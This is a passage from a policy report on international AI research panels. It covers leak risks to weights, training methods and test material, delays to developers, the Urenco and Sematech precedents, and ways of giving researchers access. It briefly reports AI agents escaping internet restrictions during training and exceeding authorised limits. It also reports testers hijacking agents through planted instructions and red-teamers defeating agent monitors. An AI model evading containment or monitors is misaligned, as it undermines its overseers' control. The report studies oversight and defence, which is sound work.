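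They would have much more trouble explaining why the agents tried to get out, because that would require studying the model and its training, which the selective approach leaves to others. The safe subjects are therefore useful mainly for containing and detecting bad behaviour, and less so for removing its causes. Containment and detection are still very useful while nobody knows how to remove those causes reliably.

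An agreement's usefulness also depends on whether the partners can check each other's compliance. ChinaTalk recommends starting with one or two manageable subjects, but also describes an earlier agreement on cyber theft between the two countries. That agreement prohibited stealing secrets "with the intent" of helping companies compete, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A channel for reporting "serious" incidents could fail in the same way, because each government would decide whether its own accidents were serious. A rule to report every AI agent that enters a foreign computer system without permission would be easier to check, because the system's owner can sometimes detect the intrusion too.

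### How long a subject stays safe

A list of safe subjects can also go out of date. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that precautions that are sufficient while a technology seems harmless may become inadequate once its military value is clear, as happened with nuclear physics. Testing whether a chatbot could write malicious software had little practical consequence when chatbots were bad at programming. Now that models find real flaws in programs that millions of people use, the test itself may show attackers where to look for them.

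Research on accidents between AI systems may also be becoming more relevant to capabilities. In 2024 Guest and Williams considered it unlikely to make AI much more capable, because it concerns how systems interact rather than what each can do. But by 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages and dividing up work, and much of what such agents can do depends on how they interact. A method that stops agents from interfering with each other could make them safer, but it could also make a team of them better at software engineering or hacking companies.

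A panel could review its list regularly and drop subjects that had become dangerous, but dropping a subject also reveals information. If the American members announced that they could no longer discuss teams of agents, their Chinese colleagues would reasonably suspect that an American company had made progress with them. The panel could reduce this problem by reviewing every subject on fixed dates and letting members withdraw without giving a reason. It could also favour subjects that should remain safe to discuss for longer. Counting the chips in a data centre will probably reveal no more about training methods in five years than it does today, whereas a technique for testing the best models has to change whenever the models do.

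## What a panel could leak, and how much that would matter

The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. Besides weights and training methods, a panel might hold large numbers of a model's answers, which someone could use to train an imitation of the model. The panel might also hold dangerous test material, such as questions and answers that experts wrote to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

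| | Which panels would hold it | Would anyone notice a leak? | Could anyone undo it? | What the receiver gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | A joint laboratory with inside access | Perhaps not, because copying leaves the original unchanged | No | A working model, whose safeguards the receiver can remove |
| **Answers in bulk** | Any panel with query access | Often, if the copier uses the developer's own service; rarely, if the answers come from the panel's records | The developer can cut off access but can't recall the answers | A cheaper way to train a model |
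| **Methods and know-how** | A joint laboratory, or any panel that hears from developers' staff in private | Rarely | No | Better models from then on, given enough chips and engineers |
| **Dangerous test material** | A panel that tests for skills in biology or hacking | Rarely, though a model's scores may jump | The panel can write new questions but can't take back knowledge | Help with an attack, or a way to cheat on the test |

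Assessment panels and most selective panels would hold very little sensitive information, so nearly all the risk of leaks comes from panels that test or study unreleased models.

### Weights, and how well developers guard them

SecurityWeek notes that a skilled intruder can copy a model's weights and leave the original file unchanged, so the developer may never discover the theft. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), UK AISI warns that anyone who downloads published weights can remove the model's safeguards, and a thief could do the same.

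Two developers have already had model weights leak through outsiders they trusted. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but within weeks hobbyists were running versions of the model on their laptops. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its older models.

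In both cases the developer chose who got the weights and relied on the recipients' promises, though neither arrangement was a research panel. Meta probably gave access to more people, with less vetting, than a joint laboratory would. The damage was also small, because LLaMA was well behind the best models of its day and Meta openly published the model's successor that July.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study. Level 1 can keep out amateurs, level 2 stops opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, and level 3 stops organised criminals and disloyal employees. Level 4 should hold against the routine operations of the leading hacking states, and level 5 might hold even when one of those states makes the theft a top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first set of detailed requirements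 for level 5, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. RAND's researchers found that companies may be unable to stop such attackers without government help, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

Companies don't announce which level they have reached, as a speaker observes in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures weren't meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. If the measures work as intended, that would put Anthropic at about level 3. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale for the protection of training methods and think most frontier developers might already meet its two lowest levels. The first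 estimate is based on the company's own description and the second on the researchers' impression, rather than on inspections.

If a panel has its own copy of the weights, attackers have a second target. If the developer protects its copy at security level 3 and the panel's laboratory only reaches level 2, a sensible attacker will target the laboratory. If the researchers work at the developer's site instead, there is no second copy to steal, but more people are in a position to leak the developer's copy.

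### Answers that can train an imitation

A company can save a lot of work by putting questions to a better model and training its own model on the answers, which engineers loosely call distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports results for smaller models trained on answers from R1, a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The largest scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97%. The smallest scored 84%, but on harder competition problems it scored only 29%, compared with R1's 80%. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that copying answers lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power.

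Passing on much of R1's ability took only about 4 billion tokens, which are units of text usually a little shorter than words. A testing panel could easily collect a comparable amount. UK AISI allows a model up to 875 million tokens for five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, and up to a billion more for ten attacks on one simulated company network. Together, these are nearly half of the 4 billion. Some of that text would be what the model read instead of wrote, and all of it would be about hacking, so training on it couldn't produce a good general imitation. But it might make a rival's model better at hacking, one of the skills governments worry about most.

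Developers have repeatedly accused competitors of this kind of copying. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it took to pass on R1's ability. OpenAI and Anthropic have the account records, but they also have a commercial interest in accusing competitors.

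If the claims are true, the copiers got what they wanted from services that anyone can pay for. A panel that queries a released model would add very little to the risk of copying. Querying an unreleased model could add more, because a rival can't buy those answers anywhere. Ho and colleagues similarly worry that the more widely their own Frontier AI Collaborative shared a model, the harder it would be to stop others from imitating it.

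### Methods and know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider methods harder to protect than weights. A company can secure its weights on a few servers, but its methods also exist in documents, messages and its employees' memories. The researchers asked 20 experts how feasible various kinds of theft were, and the experts thought attackers at every skill level could exploit human weaknesses. The researchers count employees who talk too freely at conferences or social events among the major risks. The experts said that even the idea behind the transformer was short enough to leak in a chat at a party.

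This is a problem for a panel, which depends on scientists talking freely. Protecting methods against a capable state might require isolated buildings and limits on travel and communication, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Those limits would conflict with the work of a professor on an international panel, who has to travel and talk to foreigners.

A leaked method is worth less to a company with less computing power, though. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a 27-month advantage in methods to catch up. A leak can't provide that advantage because the leader still has the method too, so the company could at best match the leader's methods while remaining far behind on chips. But it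 could sell the method to someone with more chips, and a few discoveries, such as training models to reason at length before they answer, are worth far more than the average.

The clearest proven case of AI theft involved know-how about infrastructure. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. He began in May 2022, and Google didn't discover the theft until late 2023. The verdict doesn't establish how much time anyone gained from the files.

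Other cases are less certain. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messages the year before and stolen details about the design of its technology, though not the models themselves. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken secrets when he accepted a job at OpenAI. None of these cases involved an international panel, but no panel has held such secrets.

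### Test material on dangerous subjects

The sensitive part of a biology test is usually the answer key. Examiners need it to judge whether a model's instructions would work, so it has to describe what working instructions contain, and a terrorist who obtained it wouldn't need the model.

Panels can avoid writing such keys by testing something narrower. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, asked the Chinese company's model sensitive biological questions from a private collection. CAISI recorded how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A government can learn from such a test whether a model refuses, but not whether the model would be useful to someone who wanted to kill people.

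Records of hacking tests can be dangerous as soon as they leak, because they may describe real flaws that nobody has repaired. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 experiment in which a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Those fixes were already public, but a panel's test records might describe a flaw before a fix exists.

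A leaked test also becomes as unreliable as a public one, because a developer can train its model on the questions, or train it to refuse them. CAISI's results are consistent with some training on public questions. On a public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private test, which developers couldn't have trained on, they scored 42% and 61%. The private test may also have been harder in ways that suited Opus.

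### How fast knowledge spreads without a panel

A leak from a panel matters less if rivals would soon have had the same thing anyway. The best available measure of how soon is the gap between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open models, whose developers publish the weights.

In May 2026 Epoch AI combined the results of many tests into one score and found that open models trailed closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers measured how long it had been since the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When they required the open model to have scored higher, the gap grew to six months. An earlier Epoch AI study found a gap of about three months from 2023 to October 2025.

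UK AISI's July 2026 comparison covered only hacking. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But it warned that they might not match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

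The table adds two results from Epoch AI and one from CAISI.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models on many tests | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter comparison |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two open models with closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months overall, about 4 on hacking |
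| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese with American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers put more effort into the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so outsiders can't include them in comparisons.

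### Whether secrets leak anyway

People may be tempted to conclude from figures like these that secrecy is pointless. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. By this reasoning, if anyone can download a model nearly as good within half a year, a leaky panel can't harm a developer very much.

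But a short gap can have causes other than leaked secrets. The followers may be making their own discoveries, reading published papers, hiring the leaders' former staff, or training on answers from the leaders' models. They may also be working out how to do something once they know it is possible. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public.

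Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* tries to separate these explanations. It argues that companies with little computing power probably don't innovate faster than rich ones, because testing new ideas also takes a lot of computing power. Imitation doesn't clearly favour them either, since rich companies also read their papers and hire their staff. Training on other models' answers looks like the most promising way to catch up, but it probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

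One of the essay's figures suggests that not everything leaks. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power on experiments than on the final training of their models. If they learned the leading developers' methods promptly and in full, they could skip most of those experiments. They evidently can't, so the leading developers must still have valuable secrets.

Even if some secrets leak anyway, another leak can do harm. The gaps in the table are measured from a closed model's public release, but a panel might see the model earlier. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. If the weights leaked in February, the thief would have them six months before others could download a comparable model, compared with one month if they leaked in July. A February leak would also take away most of the time that defenders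 have for repairs.

The figures suggest only that leaked weights would do little harm if the panel studied year-old models, because open models have usually overtaken those by then. They can't be used to estimate the damage from a leak involving an unreleased model or a biology answer key. Developers of open models may never reproduce such a key, and it would be just as dangerous after seven months.

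### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

One of the best-known leaks from a multinational technical project involved Urenco, a company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands in the 1970s to enrich uranium by spinning it in centrifuges. The same process can make fuel for nuclear power stations or material for bombs. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that did contract work for the project.

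In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at the Dutch plant in Almelo helping to translate German centrifuge designs, although by most accounts his security clearance didn't cover this work. A colleague became suspicious and reported him, without much effect. At the end of 1975 he went home to Pakistan with copies of designs and a list of companies that made the parts.

Pakistan was probably able to build a bomb by the mid-1980s, and it tested several in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he hadn't been properly served a summons.

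The case shows that sharing a secret can expose it to people its owner never considered. West Germany agreed to work with the Dutch, and a contractor's employee from a country outside the project ended up seeing the designs. A panel would have similar people around it, including translators, computer technicians and visiting students. The case also shows that a leak can spread far beyond its first recipient.

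The Urenco leak is weaker evidence that a research panel would leak. Urenco was set up to build centrifuges, so it had to have complete designs. A joint laboratory that builds frontier models would be in much the same position, but a panel that tests models through queries would never hold the equivalent of a blueprint. National projects have also had spies, including Klaus Fuchs, so the Urenco leak doesn't prove that multinational projects are worse. Urenco is also remembered because the leak was a disaster, while joint projects that kept their secrets get much less attention.

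The timescale is different too. Pakistan needed most of a decade to turn Khan's documents into weapons material, and the designs were still useful by then. An AI method that took ten years to use would be worthless. But Pakistan had to buy specialised parts and build a factory, whereas a company that already has the chips might use a stolen training method in its next model.

### Measuring how much a panel leaks

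Nobody knows how often a research panel would leak, but governments could learn from the bodies that already have access to frontier models. UK AISI has been tracking these models' hacking abilities since 2023. An outside auditor could count its leaks and near misses per person with access. A high rate would be a strong reason against creating the panel, though a low rate at a national institute wouldn't prove that a panel of 40 countries could do as well.

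Governments could also test for leaks by giving each participating institute a different set of harmless, invented test questions whose answers nobody could guess. If a company's model later answered one set correctly, that institute's material must have reached the company's training data. This would catch leaks of test material, but probably not information shared in conversation.

Methods are the hardest to study because companies hide what they use. But developers of open models often publish technical reports, from which outsiders can tell when they adopted a method. Suppose a developer told a panel about some methods in confidence and kept comparable ones to itself. If rivals adopted both groups equally fast, the panel would have made little difference. If they consistently adopted the methods shared with the panel months sooner, developers' fears would be justified.

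## Whether a panel would slow the leading developers

A panel could slow a developer even if it leaked nothing. It might hire away researchers, hold up releases, weaken a company's reasons to pay for its own research, or make the company wait for a committee's decisions. It might also save time, because companies that work separately on the same safety problem duplicate much of the work. An assessment panel that reads published papers would have little effect either way, so the dispute is mostly about panels that test unreleased models or do research with developers' staff.

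### Researchers with two employers

Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce, and a joint laboratory would probably recruit many of them from frontier developers. Ho and colleagues worry more that this would harm safety research than that it would slow developers down. They think safety research may go best close to where companies build the models, because researchers there understand the systems they are trying to make safe. For example, a researcher at a developer might hear from a colleague that the latest training run behaved oddly in its second week. At a joint laboratory, she could study the finished model but might never hear about the odd behaviour during training. The company would also lose someone who could recognise a dangerous result.

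As a remedy, Ho and colleagues propose dual appointments at the developer and the laboratory. If ten researchers each spent two days a week at the laboratory, the company would lose the equivalent of four full-time researchers, but all ten would keep working with its models. This arrangement makes security harder, because the researchers would spend those two days among people who would like to know about their work at the company. They may also have divided loyalties when the laboratory wants to publish a result that embarrasses the company. Ho and colleagues add that the problem may shrink if safety work becomes an established practice of its own, separate from developing models.

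Losing safety researchers might not delay a company's next model, but Ho and colleagues also want to recruit people who don't yet work on safety. Some of these recruits would presumably be engineers who make models more capable, and losing them would slow the company directly.

### Waiting for reviews and committees

A developer that lets a panel test a model before release may have to wait for the results. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how many days outside testing adds. The closest figures come from the US government's interventions in June 2026, when a new executive order allowed officials up to 30 days with a model. AP (2026) reported on 26 June that Anthropic's Fable 5 had been unavailable for two weeks. OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 approved customers and expected to release it more widely "in the coming weeks". These figures are a poor guide to how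 long testing takes, because 30 days is a maximum and Anthropic's two weeks included negotiations with officials.

A panel adds less delay if it tests a model at the same time as the developer does. If the developer needs three weeks and the panel needs four, the panel holds up the release by one week. The developer loses a week of sales, but its work on the next model stays on schedule unless the panel's testers need the same engineers or chips.

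Committees can take much longer than tests. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), an international standard for managing AI risks took four to five years to develop. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considered that far too long. The ITER reactor, also an international project, is years late. But a slow committee delays a developer only if the developer needs its permission, and companies kept releasing models while the experts worked on the standard. A panel that voted on every release could hold up a model for as long as its members disagreed. A fixed deadline would limit that delay, provided the company was free to release the model afterwards even without a report.

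### What a delay does to a lead

Developers worry about delay largely because of their rivals. If we measure a lead in months between release dates, the effect of a panel is a simple sum:

New lead = old lead − (leader's delay − rival's delay) − months the rival gains from what is shared

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and the panel's review takes one month.

| | Leader's delay | Rival's delay | Rival's gain from sharing | New lead |
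|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the leader waits** | 1 month | 0 | 0 | 3 months |
| **Both wait** | 1 month | 1 month | 0 | 4 months |
| **Only the leader waits, and the rival learns something useful** | 1 month | 0 | 2 months | 1 month |

These inputs are illustrative. Four months is close to the average gap between open and closed models, but the rival's two-month gain is a guess and could as easily be zero. With these numbers, the leader should worry more about the information the panel's members receive than about the delay.

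The calculation covers only one model. If the leader keeps training its next model during each review, every model comes out a month late and the lead stays at three months. If it pauses training during each review while the rival continues, the delays add up and the rival catches up after four reviews.

A panel that only the most cautious developer joins puts that developer at a disadvantage. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, made a similar complaint about the restrictions on Fable 5. He told reporters that if the government wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", because Chinese companies didn't have to wait for the American government.

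A panel can also speed up the leading developer if shared work saves it more time than the panel takes. Competing chipmakers tried sharing work in the 1980s.

### The Sematech consortium

Fourteen American semiconductor companies that were losing market share to Japanese competitors founded Sematech, a research consortium, in 1987. The US government paid about half of the consortium's roughly $200 million annual budget. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a $1 million minimum and a $15 million maximum. Sematech worked on manufacturing technology and didn't design or sell chips, so its members still competed with each other.

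Economists disagree about whether such a consortium raises or lowers its members' spending on their own research. Companies may spend too little on research that rivals can copy, in which case a consortium could commit them all to spending more. Or they may be running the same experiments, in which case they could share the results and spend less. If 14 companies each pay $1 million to test the same machine, they could save $13 million by sharing the results of one test.

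*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared research spending by members of Sematech with that of other American semiconductor firms between 1970 and 1993, using data on 71 firms, including six of the 14 members. The members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while the other firms' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. After adjusting for each firm's age, its usual spending, its spending the year before, and industry-wide changes, the paper estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points would have been about $300 million in 1991, or 9% of what all the firms in the sample would otherwise have spent.

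Irwin and Klenow attribute the reduction in members' research spending to less duplication. This is plausible, and Intel believed that it had saved $200–300 million through better manufacturing, for a contribution of about $17 million a year. But lower spending doesn't show that members made faster progress. They may have learned as much as before for less money, or they may have learned less. Irwin and Klenow also looked at productivity, but the figures for individual firms fluctuated too much to show whether Sematech had any effect. The comparison between members and non-members is also limited, because firms didn't join at random and Sematech may have changed what non-members spent.

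Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found more serious problems. They couldn't reproduce many of the results from the original data, and they report that one published reduction of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms in that data weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, but their estimates still varied a lot with the choice of firms and years. They tentatively conclude that Sematech reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

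They also point out that sharing can lead companies to do more research. Suppose two AI companies each need a $60 million secure testing system before they can start a $50 million project that would earn $100 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the cost of one testing system, each spends $80 million in total and gains $20 million, so cooperation speeds both companies up.

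The members' behaviour is better evidence than the statistics. When the government subsidy ended in 1996, they increased their own funding of Sematech, which they presumably wouldn't have done if it had been holding them back. Sematech had at first refused Japanese applicants, but it later became International Sematech, with eight American and five foreign members. But three of the original members had left by 1993, complaining that Sematech was giving money to equipment makers instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

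Sematech also used something like dual appointments. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months. Several executives said that its technology spread most easily through personal contact, which could help joint research but also make secrets harder to keep. Smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the fees or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Small AI developers might have the same difficulty, and a panel that borrowed staff from every developer would probably slow them the most.

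Sematech at first barred equipment makers from selling jointly developed machines to non-members for a year, to give companies a reason to pay for membership. It dropped the rule in 1991 after non-members and the equipment makers objected. An AI panel could hardly apply such a rule to safety research, because non-members' models would keep a dangerous flaw for a year after the panel found a fix.

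Flamm and Wang draw a lesson from economic theory that would be easier to copy. In the models, companies that share all their results tend to leave the spending to others if each decides alone how much to contribute, but do much more useful research if they agree on contributions together. Real consortia are more complicated, but a panel would be wise to fix each developer's contribution in advance.

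Sematech is a good precedent for sharing tools that every company needs but none sells, such as secure test environments or software for monitoring AI agents. It is a weaker precedent for sharing training methods, which are more like the chip designs that Sematech's members kept to themselves.

### Whether slowing would be a loss

Many people who build frontier models would like the option of slowing down, although the discussion so far has counted delay as a drawback. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

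The signatories fear that AI systems will speed up AI research until models improve faster than people can understand or control them. Society might then need time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. So the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi stresses that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

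Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each developer might prefer that everyone slowed down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. A promise to slow down is therefore worth little unless others can check it. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* makes this point about the letter. A research panel could help by working out how to check such promises. In September a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to agree on a pace themselves, with third-party verification, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

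AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" more narrowly than slowing all AI research, as moderating when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. Under that definition, a company could improve its models freely until they approached that level, and a panel's main job would be to measure how close they were.

Amodei made the case at greater length in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI's contribution to its own improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside developers, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised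 that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

A company can take the first step alone, but the other two only work if its rivals join in. If every company waits a month, a four-month lead is still four months, so an agreement on pace suits the companies that are already ahead, including Anthropic. Companies that are behind might reasonably suspect that they would be agreeing to stay behind. That makes an agreement harder to reach, even if Amodei is right about the danger.

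President Trump takes the opposite view. Rendall and colleagues quote his declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the Associated Press reported in September that he had ruled out "putting on brakes". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". According to ETV Bharat, he suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

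The case against slowing down is strongest if the first country to build much more capable AI gains a lasting advantage. Each month of delay would then increase the chance that a less careful rival builds it first. Slowing down would also postpone any good the models might do, for example in medicine. As in Zuckerberg's example, a company can delay a risky model without an international agreement, but only if it notices the risk and is willing to lose some ground.

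Rendall and colleagues reply that a race would leave less time to learn how to control very capable AI. They also doubt that China is currently racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The United States doesn't always behave as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China. If China isn't racing, an American delay would do less harm than Trump and Zuckerberg suppose. But China's intentions could change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race might lead China to join one.

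### How long developers have already paused

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work in the summer of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. The two-week pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, so a pause can interrupt evaluators' work as well as developers'.

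These pauses were about as long as the one-month review in the example, or somewhat shorter. OpenAI seems to have stayed among the leaders despite pausing, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after lifting the hold. Nobody outside the company can tell how much earlier the model would have been ready without the hold. The two companies also paused at around the same time, so neither had much chance to overtake the other, though competitors that did not pause may have gained on both.

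A second interruption at OpenAI was more open-ended. On 20 September, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

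These delays happened because OpenAI couldn't reliably contain its own agents, not because of an international panel. A panel could work on better containment. If a shared standard took each developer's engineers three days to adopt and prevented one two-week pause, a company that avoided the pause would save a net 11 days.

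## Ways to give researchers access without giving away the work

A developer can give researchers access without handing them a copy of its best model. It can answer their questions, lend them an old model, invite them to its offices, or run their tests on a sealed computer that neither side can look inside. Developers have tried each of these in some form, usually with national institutes or non-profit testers rather than an international panel.

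| | Research it allows | What it protects | What can still escape | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Query access** | Tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Weights and training methods | Answers in bulk, and how capable the model is | Computing power and some staff time |
| **Older models** | Study of weights and internal workings | The newest models and methods | Design features that newer models still share | Little, once the model has lost its commercial value |
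| **Work on the premises** | Investigations of training, monitoring and accidents | Files, which stay with the developer | Whatever visitors remember | A lot of staff time |
| **Secure enclave** | Secret tests of a secret model | Both the weights and the test questions | Whatever results leave the enclave | Engineering and legal work |

### Questions to an unreleased model

Query access is the most common arrangement. In 2024 UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. That December they reported on their tests of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in hacking, biology and software development. The tests showed that institutes from two countries could examine the same model before the public had it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the American centre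 signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Government testers can get much more access than paying customers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI unpublished prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, and access to the models it uses to watch for misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. American testers found two flaws in OpenAI's systems that its engineers at first considered useless to an attacker. By combining these flaws with a known trick, planting hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads, the testers took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. Government testers also found a way around Anthropic's safeguards that was so serious that the company rebuilt the whole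 safeguard architecture.

These results are a strong argument for query access, since an attacker could have exploited the same flaws without seeing the weights. The work takes some of the developer's time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* mentions daily contact with the testers during critical phases. The work is also voluntary, as UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* points out, and the dispute over British access in autumn 2026 showed how quickly it can stop.

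A developer can limit the risk of imitation by capping the number of questions and keeping the answers on its own machines. It is harder to stop testers from learning how capable the model is, because that is the purpose of the test.

Tests just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. For example, a tester who can only send questions to a model won't find out whether anyone reads the company's security alerts.

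### Older models for work that needs weights

Researchers can't build a lie detector with query access alone. They could do much of the work on a retired model, whose year-old weights would do little harm if they leaked. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which had been its best model the year before. A more cautious company could lend its old weights to a panel under contract.

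Old weights reveal a model's design, such as how many layers it has and how they fit together. If the developer still uses that design, a rival would learn something about its current models, though not which data the developer trained them on or in what order.

The larger drawback is that results from an old model may not hold for a new one. A lie detector that catches 95% of the old model's lies might catch 60% of the new one's, perhaps because the new model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The panel could develop the detector on the old model and ask the developer to try it on the new one, which would require far less access than doing all the research on the new model. But the panel would have to trust the developer to run the detector properly and report a disappointing result.

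### Researchers on the developer's premises

Outsiders who work inside a company can examine things they could not learn about through questions alone. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

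The best-documented visit followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days, then asked them back twice. They spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to search through records too long for people to read.

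On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, the company gave them a set of 1,196 on the third visit, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. They revised the report substantially because of the second set. When a panel negotiates access, it should therefore insist on the right to request more data after seeing the first batch, since the company will choose that batch before anyone knows what matters.

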